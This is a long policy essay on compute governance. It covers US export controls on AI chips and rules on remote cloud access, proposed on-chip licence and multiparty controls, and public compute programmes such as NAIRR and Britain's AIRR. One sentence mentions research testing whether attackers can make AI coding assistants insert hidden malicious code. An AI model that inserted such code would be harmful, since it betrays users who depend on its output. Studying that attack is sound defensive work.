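Export controls usually work by requiring a licence, so their effect depends largely on how officials treat applications. Officials nearly always refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", but consider each one on its merits under case-by-case review. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system.

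BIS identifies AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives a similar score at either length. In October 2023 BIS set the main limit for this score at 4,800.

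Nvidia's H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, about half the limit.

A chip that scores below 4,800 may still be controlled. The 2023 rule also limited processing power relative to a chip's area, so that manufacturers couldn't get around the threshold by dividing a powerful processor into several small ones. The government has since restricted the H20 as well. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Nvidia can send it only to vetted Chinese companies.

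### From a ban to conditional sales

The first major rule, in October 2022, also used the 4,800 figure, but covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly. BIS dropped the data-exchange condition in its 2023 rules, which also covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Lawyers still disagree about that phrase.

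Under these rules, exporters could sell to most countries without a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before November 2026 they needed licences to sell to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China or certain other countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world. The Biden administration sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps for most other countries and a near-total ban for countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that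 companies were then unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed the rule only in November 2026.

Meanwhile, the government had relaxed its policy towards China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it reads and writes its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, meets both conditions, although it has more than three times the processing performance allowed in 2023.

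Several of the policy's other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS also wants to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's.

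The remaining conditions are meant to prevent misuse. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name any remote users from Macau and seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

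President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra (2026), a legal news service, reports. The US government collects the fee as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

### Controls on making chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security designed its two 2023 rules to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them, because a ban on sales would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equally good chips. One of the rules, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chipmaking equipment that had begun a year earlier.

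These controls depend on what a factory makes as well as on the machine. According to Holland & Knight (2024), an American law firm, the definition of an advanced chip that BIS adopted in December 2024 includes processors of the "16/14 nanometre" generation or finer, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. An exporter may therefore need a licence to sell a machine to a factory that makes such chips, even if it could freely sell the same machine to a factory that makes simpler ones.

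BIS also began to control high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. A Chinese company that makes a fast processor may still be unable to get the memory it needs. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The same package contained two new "foreign direct product" rules, which extend American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Without this extension, a foreign equipment maker could make the sales that American companies had to refuse.

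Another way around the ban is to design an AI chip and pay a factory in a third country to make it. Contract manufacturers must therefore presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to do so. It relies partly on where the designer is based, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers can't qualify for one of the trusted categories. Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved face immediate disruption, although the rule isn't aimed at Israel.

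### Limits on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. The practice appeared to be legal because BIS had advised that export rules did not cover computing services, since the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology.

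The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply "a significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will presume that the exporter knew if the data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking about them.

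The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as a single system. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. At the speed Meta achieved with its chips, these would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and about four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute in one place for smaller models and a lot of inference, but not enough to train the largest models quickly. They might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems.

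The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Another provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. For example, a Malaysian hospital group with no Chinese customers would need a licence for its chips, but an American cloud company operating in Malaysia might not.

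BIS may lack the legal authority for all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS now says its existing rules already covered some of these arrangements, including data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke these rules to report themselves, which puts any company that relied on the earlier guidance in a difficult position.

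### Proposed limits inside chips

Ansari points out that export controls provide no way to detect whether someone has diverted a chip or combined many weaker ones. Limits built into a chip would stay with it if it were moved.

A cap on chip-to-chip networking would hamper large training runs because their chips constantly exchange results and would spend most of their time waiting for them. The cap would be less effective against inference, because a small group of chips can answer questions on its own. It would also hamper training less if developers found ways to train models with less communication between chips.

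Renewable licences would make owning a chip more like having a subscription. In a design that Ansari describes, the thousands of small security blocks proposed for on-chip metering would also check licences. Each block would work as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, and the chip sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority returns a licence containing that number, with a digital signature that only the authority can produce.
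3. The block checks the signature against a key fixed in the chip during manufacture.
4. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to its allowance of operations.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the block switches off circuits that the chip needs.

Because the random number changes each time, the owner can't use an old licence again.

Suppose each licence covered 30 days of work at the speed Meta achieved, or about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP per chip. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP per chip, so the developer would need a first licence and two renewals. The authority could stop the run at either renewal without sending anyone to the data centre.

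Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would give this job to a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data would pass through this processor, so it could apply more complicated rules than a simple allowance. One enclosure is also easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who broke into it would defeat the whole system. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

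Multiparty control would divide the power to grant a licence. For example, two rival governments and an international inspectorate could each hold a signing key, and chips would begin a very large training run only with all three signatures. Either government could then stop a run it considered dangerous, but it could also stop a harmless one to hold back a competitor. Requiring only two signatures would remove this veto, but the inspectorate and one government could then approve a run over the other government's objections.

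Limits on the overall pace of development, such as production quotas or a compute reserve, would not require officials to judge individual users. The American controls already aim to slow AI development in one country, whereas a worldwide quota would slow it everywhere. Both approaches become less effective as methods improve, a risk that Sastry and colleagues list. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a fixed stock of chips could do what once took eight times as many. Officials would have to keep tightening a quota to maintain its effect.

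### What the controls have achieved

Very few advanced American chips reached China legally in the first half of 2026, although the United States had begun to allow sales. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

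By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

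These shipments are a small share of Nvidia's business, but they matter for training. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved, 10,000 H200s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in less than four months. The stock in Hong Kong was about 37 times the size of the cluster Meta used.

Those 600,000 chips stayed out of the mainland because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Washington had authorised sales to ten Chinese companies. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in comments relayed by The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused to accept the H200s even before Nvidia stopped sending them. H200 shipments since January are therefore better evidence of Chinese import policy than of the effect of the American ban.

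Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are a better test, because the United States still bars their export to China. The Indian Express reports that American officials have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of training on Blackwell chips anyway. A recent study seemed to support the accusation, finding numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the use of Blackwell hardware.

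If the study is right, the ban did not stop some of China's best developers from using the chips. The patterns can't show how many chips they used or whether smugglers supplied them. Before November 2026, a developer might have rented Blackwell chips in another country without breaking any rule that BIS was then enforcing. Trade statistics can't distinguish renting from smuggling either. A rise in Malaysia's imports could mean that its data centres were serving Chinese customers, that traders were sending chips on to China, or both. Anyone estimating the number of smuggled chips has to separate the two first, and a wrong guess about rented compute can change the estimate a great deal.

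Remote access seems to have mattered. When BIS restricted it, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting the rule reversed, but his remark suggests that Chinese companies did not already have all the compute they needed.

James reports that Chinese-made chips had taken over the home market by August 2026. This is weaker evidence of technical success than it appears, because Beijing was limiting the main foreign alternative, and a company that can't import an H200 may buy a Chinese chip even if it is worse. Republic World reports that Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power while Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The government seems willing to accept a shortage now to build up domestic suppliers.

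The controls probably encouraged that choice, since they showed how easily Washington could cut off supplies. They also make it harder to carry out by denying Chinese factories the best equipment and memory. Market share can't separate these effects, so figures for the number and quality of the chips Chinese factories produce would be more useful.

### One act or two categories

An export ban and a disabled licence both leave someone without compute, so taxonomies that sort instruments by what they do class both as restriction. Sastry and colleagues mostly separate them, because a ban is usually based on a prediction about what someone will do, while a licence is usually disabled after a breach.

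Ansari, who puts both under enforcement, defines it as "constraining or penalising non-compliant behaviour". Export controls fit this definition badly. A Chinese hospital that wants H100s to read X-rays has not broken any rule, but it can't buy them. If the ban counts as enforcing a general policy of keeping advanced chips out of China, then every restriction counts as enforcing the policy behind it, and the category loses its purpose.

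A better way to compare the instruments is to ask what triggers each one and what the authority has to find out first.

| Instrument | Trigger | What the authority must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports to a country | The buyer's location or headquarters | Who the buyer is |
| Licence requirement for remote access | Planned or actual use | Who the customers are and how much compute they get |
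| Export blacklisting of a smuggler | A breach | That the smuggler helped evade the rules |
| Refusal to renew a chip's licence after an illegal training run | A breach | That the run took place and exceeded the limit |
| Networking cap | None, because it always applies | Nothing about the user |

The November 2026 rule supports the view that restriction and enforcement are the same act with different triggers. BIS requires licences for chips going to Malaysia because it expects some buyers there to divert them. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face new licence requirements, along with import restrictions and other penalties. BIS thus uses the same legal tool as a precaution in one case and a punishment in the other.

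The buyer would notice the difference, however, because a company can avoid a penalty by obeying the rule, whereas a Chinese university can't avoid a ban on sales to China by behaving well. Penalties therefore influence conduct in a way that bans on whole groups don't. They also require proof, and a company accused of an illegal training run should be able to contest the evidence. A buyer banned because of its location has little to contest. A penalty can also end once the offender has made amends, while a precautionary ban lasts as long as the perceived danger.

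Enforcement also includes more than withholding compute. A court that fines or imprisons a smuggler is enforcing the export rules without changing anyone's access to chips. People also break export bans, so the bans themselves need customs checks, investigations and prosecutions. If enforcement were only a type of restriction, the taxonomy would have no place for these measures.

A networking cap fits neither description easily. It prevents a prohibited use of compute, while a penalty punishes that use afterwards. The cap works without evidence about any particular user, but it also blocks users who have permission.

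So withholding compute is one act, and its trigger should be recorded separately. Enforcement still deserves its own heading, because it includes measures that don't involve compute and because every restriction needs some way of dealing with people who ignore it. The heading works best if it records what happens when someone breaks the rule each instrument sets. BIS can respond to violations of the cloud rule by restricting future exports, but a production quota without inspectors or penalties would include no way to respond to violations.

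### Objections and replies

Critics of restriction worry that it concentrates power. An authority that controls access to compute can decide who gets to build advanced AI, and might favour allies or silence opponents. The danger grows with the technology used to restrict access. A government that refuses an export licence leaves the buyer with the chips it already has, but a government that controls renewable licences for those chips could shut them down too.

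Sastry and colleagues recommend using compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. The law usually deals with harm by punishing wrongdoers afterwards. Prior restraint makes more sense when the harm would be too large or permanent for punishment to put right. BIS justifies the cloud rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Weapons of mass destruction are a much stronger reason for blocking access in advance than disinformation, which people can produce with modest amounts of compute.

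The same paper also recommends substantive and procedural safeguards for every control. These could include published criteria, reasons for refusals and a right of appeal. Multiparty control, which would require several independent bodies to agree before anyone disabled a chip, could also help.

Current American practice offers less protection than this. The January 2026 policy took effect the day it was published, because the export control statute exempts such rules from the usual advance notice and public comment. BIS invited comments on the cloud rule only after it was in force. The 25 per cent fee raises a different concern, because it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse.

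Another objection is that restriction drives countries apart. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that China's government called the new controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and complained that they disrupt global supply chains. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures. A country that makes its own chips no longer has to accept American conditions, and outsiders lose the visibility that Anderljung wanted to preserve.

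The usual reply is to revise controls periodically. Officials can relax limits on chips that are no longer among the most powerful, which keeps controls focused on the greatest risks and gives other countries less reason to build substitutes. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the way for H200 sales, Kessler argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (BIS, 2026). Trump has since suggested that Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once better ones have replaced them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

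The H200 episode shows the limits of this reply. The US relaxed its policy, and China then kept most of the chips out. A buyer that has lost confidence in a supplier may not return when the supplier is willing to sell again, especially if the next rule could change the terms, so revising policy probably does more to prevent a split than to repair one.

Restriction also burdens people who pose no threat. Exporters must investigate their customers' customers, and companies in the five newly listed countries face delays that their American competitors can avoid. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the cloud rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, The Vanguard USA reports. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that demand from other customers was high enough to prevent any effect on total revenue.

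Both could be right about Nvidia, because it can sell a chip in Texas if it can't ship it to Malaysia. The Malaysian customer still has to do without the chip or wait for a licence. Exemptions reduce this kind of harm, and BIS has granted some for recommender systems and for users below the 12 million threshold.

Narrower rules burden legitimate users less but are harder to enforce. BIS could spare the Malaysian hospital group by requiring licences only from buyers with Chinese customers, as the cloud rule already does elsewhere. It would then have to rely on each data centre's account of whom it serves. The blanket requirement for five countries suggests that BIS doesn't yet trust those accounts. Better monitoring would give it less reason to restrict every buyer in a country because some might cheat.

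## Promotion instruments, and whether subsidy counts as governance

A government that promotes access to compute can pick individual research projects to support, favour a class of users such as small companies, or pay for chip factories and let the chips be sold on the open market. This choice largely determines whether a subsidy steers AI development or just produces more of it.

### Public computing for research

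The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates, began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers free access to government supercomputers and to services that companies donate. In September 2026 NSF reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, and it announced an operations centre to make the programme permanent. The centre will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The money is for coordinating suppliers, supporting users and running a national portal.

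Under the rules in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), users must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, though they rarely need American citizenship. Their project must involve AI, and they must use the computing time within 12 months and make the results openly available. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from a government computing centre in Illinois, is open to universities, non-profits and public agencies, and to start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants.

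At least two reviewers assess whether the team behind each short proposal is ready and needs the resources, and whether the project fits the programme's focus areas, which include scientific discovery and making AI more interpretable and secure. A committee with a representative from every supplier, including the companies, then matches successful proposals to particular machines or services. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, which could matter to someone studying flaws in a partner's product.

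The programme depends heavily on those partners. According to UIDP, a network of universities and companies, NSF had invested $30 million by the time the pilot had made about 340 awards, and companies were contributing another $80 million a year in kind. The partners can also stop contributing. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

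Researchers can apply by several routes for free time on the two supercomputers in Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), which the state has largely paid for. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, from the same generation as the H100, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a page from UKRI, the national research funding agency. Zenith in Cambridge replaced an older machine in October 2026. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the government's £36 million would increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold.

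| AIRR route | Who can apply | Chip-hours per project | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Small-business route | UK-registered micro, small and medium businesses developing AI products before launch | 20,000 | 3 months |
| Open access call (closed July 2026) | UK-based researchers and developers working in priority areas of science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

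Officials quickly assess each application to the Gateway route and sort it into one of three tiers. They serve the top tier first, using a partial lottery if there isn't enough computing time, and give priority to people who have never used AIRR. UKRI runs the small-business route separately.

The government used a more demanding process for its *AI open access call* (2026), which had a budget of 8 million chip-hours. Each applicant had to review up to five other proposals. Projects had to fall within fields such as fusion energy, medical research and materials science, and applicants had to show that they needed more compute to make progress. Officials can interrupt a selected project if an urgent national need arises.

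None of these routes provides money, and companies have to contribute some of their own. Under the Gateway rules, free computing can make up at most 70 per cent of the cost of a small company's feasibility study and 25 per cent of the cost of a large company's later development work. A small company that receives £70,000 worth of computing for a feasibility study must therefore spend at least £30,000 on staff and other costs.

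The European Union's AI factories combine public supercomputers with training and technical help, and give priority to start-ups and small businesses. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19. It also planned up to five much larger "gigafactories", which public and private investors would fund together. Each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI.

### How public machines compare with private ones

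Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public machine, opened fully in July 2025. That year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that its Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips. Isambard-AI therefore had 2.7 per cent as many chips as one private cluster. NAIRR had even fewer chips of this generation. The government systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 included 1,360 H100s and GH200s, and NAIRR shares some of these with other programmes.

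What researchers can do with the chips matters more than how many there are. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI would need more than seven months to repeat that run at the speed Meta achieved, even if Britain stopped all other work on it. The largest award in the open access call was 1.4 million chip-hours, less than 5 per cent of what Meta's run used. If the government had given the call's entire budget to one project, that project would have had about 10^25 FLOP of compute, roughly the threshold in the EU AI Act.

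Programmes of this size can influence which scientific projects go ahead, but they can't yet change who builds the largest models. They usually divide computing time among many applicants, which makes such a change even less likely. Britain has promised to expand AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, but private clusters are growing too.

### Cheaper access, chip factories and exports

India subsidises compute rental instead of owning most of the machines. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Approved private companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the rental price for eligible start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. The original target was 10,000 chips, and by late 2025 the government said it had secured about 38,000. The subsidy lets the state support far more chips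 than it could buy outright, but it favours people who already have some money, because users must still pay most of the bill.

Subsidies for chip factories affect users less directly. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing. Officials choose which factories to support and attach conditions, such as a ten-year limit on expanding advanced chipmaking in China. They don't choose the factories' customers, so a careless AI developer can buy the resulting chips, as can a university. Sastry and colleagues expect that, as private investment grows, governments will find it harder to speed up AI progress through such support.

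Export promotion gives the state more influence over who gets compute. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. Officials choose among the proposals, and the winners get priority for federal loans, guarantees and other support, but must still obey export controls. The stated aim is to spread American AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's rivals.

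### Proposals for reserved and shared compute

No government has set aside a large share of the world's AI chips for safety or defensive work, but Sastry and colleagues offer two main arguments for doing so. Safe AI may cost more to build than accident-prone AI, and a subsidy could cover part of the difference, which some researchers call a "safety tax". Governments could also pay for inference, so that hospitals or power companies could use defensive AI systems without training their own. Recipients would still need supervision. Sastry and colleagues point out that poorly supervised science funding has sometimes paid for unjustifiably risky research, and they see the same danger in subsidised compute.

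Ordinary research programmes already support some of this work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR to test whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Such a team has to compete with projects on crop pests and cancer treatment. A reserve would guarantee safety research a fixed share, but officials would have to define "safety research", and developers would have a reason to describe their ordinary work as safety research.

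Sharing compute with poorer countries would address a very unequal distribution. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to estimates in IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. All other countries, including rich ones, share the remaining 5 per cent or so.

Sastry and colleagues advise against simply reserving chips for delivery to poorer countries, because many lack the electricity, water supply and specialists that a large data centre needs. They prefer long-term technical and financial help, or data centres that several countries build together. Remote access to existing machines would be quicker, but the provider would need a way to check that it reached the intended people. They also see a conflict with security, because a government might want to send chips only to countries that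 can prevent theft and misuse, and those tend to be richer.

A joint international project would select users mainly through membership. Its supporters usually cite CERN as a precedent, but the comparison is imperfect. CERN's members gain little military or commercial advantage from taking home experimental results, while a member of an AI project could take home a copy of a powerful model. The AI project's members would therefore have to agree on who receives the models as well as who uses the chips.

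### Which subsidies count as governance

On a broad view, compute governance includes any state action that changes who has compute. GovAI comes close to this view when it describes compute governance as using compute to pursue AI policy goals and lists "supporting domestic industries" as one of them. On a narrow view, promotion counts only if it steers AI towards a stated public aim. AISafety.info's phrase "promoting beneficial usage" fits the narrow view, since a subsidy given regardless of how people use the compute doesn't promote any particular use.

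Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues seem to have had a similar concern. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, they criticised the government review for lacking adequate plans to ensure that people used compute responsibly. They wanted "tiered access", in which larger requests for compute would face a more thorough review, and GovAI recommended the same for NAIRR. AIRR now examines large requests more closely than small ones, but most of its criteria concern scientific merit, and one covers ethical and responsible research.

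The narrow view needs a tighter definition, because almost every subsidy has a stated public aim. Chip subsidies, for example, are supposed to create jobs and secure supplies. A more useful definition would count a subsidy as governance only if its aim concerns what people do with AI and the authority selects recipients or sets conditions to achieve that aim. Under the broad view, all the programmes below count, though chip-factory grants are a less clear case because they change the total supply more directly than its distribution.

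| Programme | Does it count on the narrow view? |
|---|---|
| AIRR open access call | Yes, because officials select projects in priority sciences |
| NAIRR | Yes, because reviewers consider its focus areas and users must publish their results |
| EU AI factories | Partly, because they favour small companies but support many uses |
| IndiaAI Mission price subsidy | Partly, because it widens access but leaves most choices to users |
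| Chip-factory grants | No, because officials don't choose the factories' customers or how they use the chips |
| American AI Exports Program | Yes, if spreading American AI counts as a public aim |
| Compute reserved for safety work | Yes, by design |
| Joint international project | Only if the members agree on what it is for |

The best argument for the broad view is consistency. Nearly everyone in the field treats the American ban on selling advanced chips to China as compute governance, although it blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. The American AI Exports Program helps send similar chips to other countries for many uses, so by the same standard it should count as compute governance too.

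The broad view has no obvious limit, since cheap electricity, fast planning permission and company tax cuts can all help someone build a data centre. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses a more manageable category, "public compute", which it defines loosely in terms of government funding that provides for particular groups. This would include AIRR and the Indian subsidy but exclude tax cuts and chip factories.

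The broad view is better for a list of instruments, as long as the list includes only measures that governments deliberately aim at compute. Leaving out chip subsidies would hide some of the largest sums that governments spend in this area. A legislator who wants to know whether a subsidy will make AI safer or more useful should also apply the narrow test, because a country could spend billions on factories and have no influence over how the chips are used.

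### Whether researchers need compute most

Public compute programmes rest on the belief that researchers lack compute and would do better work with more of it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers to test this. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which CSET first published in 2023. CSET collected contact details for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences while at American institutions, and for 3,894 people working in industry. In mid-2022 it received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, equal to about 1.7 per cent of the people on those lists. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

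Respondents considered the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. If the budget of their latest project doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents reported abandoning or rejecting projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

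Seventy-six per cent of respondents had still revised a project at least sometimes because they didn't have enough compute, and heavy users worried about it most. The people most likely to apply to programmes that aim to widen access may therefore be those who already use the most compute. CSET warns that providing large-scale compute could therefore worsen existing inequalities. AIRR's priority for first-time users is a sensible response, although it covers only the Gateway route.

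The survey also found no significant difference between university and industry researchers in the chip-hours used for their most compute-intensive projects. But chip-hours don't account for differences in chip quality, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. NAIRR's list for January 2026 still included 472 V100s, an older Nvidia chip with about an eighth of the H100's peak speed. Two researchers could each report 1,000 chip-hours when one had used about eight times as much compute.

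Researchers may also have adapted their work to the compute they have. One respondent deliberately chose projects that didn't need much. Someone who gave up on training large models years ago might truthfully say that compute never stops a project, even though the shortage shaped their career. The survey is therefore good evidence about what limits researchers' current work, but weaker evidence about what they would do with much more compute. The results also call for caution because the response rate was low and most respondents answered before chatbots became popular.

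Musser, lead author on CSET's original report, drew a stronger conclusion and urged policymakers to help universities and companies find talented people. He suspected policymakers might prefer buying chips because talent policies can be politically sensitive and slow to produce results. Later evidence points the other way for compute-intensive research, where teams made up only of academics have become less common, especially in work on foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt. Compute may not have caused the whole decline, since companies also pay higher salaries and have more data.

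Evidence from the programmes is thin. NSF says that many NAIRR teams did research that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible, but it runs the programme and has an interest in its success. Counting projects also doesn't show what the same people would have done without help. AIRR's partial lotteries offer a better test, because officials could compare what applicants of similar quality produced over the next few years after winning or losing by chance.

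### Cash, computing time or access to models

When CSET gave respondents a list of things the government could provide, 325 chose grant funding and 268 chose computing resources. Respondents could choose both, and many did. The argument for grants is that researchers know their own needs. A researcher who lacks a programmer can use a grant to hire one, but can use free chip-hours only for computing. Some respondents doubted that officials could predict what researchers would need or keep public machines up to date. Moving work to an unfamiliar machine also takes time and technical help.

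There are good replies to this. Universities with grants have to bid against much richer companies for a limited supply of compute, as Sastry and colleagues note, so some of the extra cash may just push up prices. Companies that lend spare computing capacity to NAIRR might not donate the same value in money. A government also has more control over computing time than over cash, because it can pause a user's access but can't easily recover a salary that a university has paid. That control is useful for governance but doesn't always help the researcher.

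Credits that researchers can spend with any approved cloud company give them more choice than hours on one public machine. The credits can still only be spent on compute, so they don't help a researcher who mainly needs a programmer.

Another option is to give researchers access to finished models. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) argued that NAIRR should offer this in addition to compute, through an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Researchers could have spent their computing budgets on this access.

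Their main argument was cost. They estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, needed less than $100 of compute. The study probably used fewer than 10,000 short prompts, which would have cost about $24 at OpenAI's prices. Training a model the size of Gopher, a large DeepMind model of the time, cost roughly $9.5 million. For the same money, the government could have given about 19,000 American doctoral students in AI five times the bias study's budget each.

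An API also makes misuse easier to prevent, because the host can watch for suspicious requests and limit access to the most dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that models trained with NAIRR's compute should be available through an API. GovAI (2023) published a submission to the British review in which Whittlestone and her co-signatories applied the argument to AIRR. They wrote that if academics need public compute partly to examine the most advanced models, giving them access to those models may be more direct.

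One objection is that a company can change or withdraw its model, which makes experiments hard to repeat. It could also refuse to help critics. Anderljung and colleagues recognised that companies might be reluctant to give access, and proposed paying them or persuading them that independent scrutiny would win public trust. Neither approach would guarantee access if a developer had something to hide.

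An ordinary API is also too limited for research on how a model works internally. Anderljung and colleagues replied that a better API could let outsiders adjust a model or analyse its internal workings without receiving a copy. NSF is supporting a version of this through the National Deep Inference Fabric, which will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The Fabric runs partly on a public supercomputer, so even this access requires public compute.

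Anderljung and colleagues expected developers to become less willing to let people download their best models. Two years later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for download. Researchers could study it without an API, but they still needed chips to run it. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of ten 80-gigabyte H100s.

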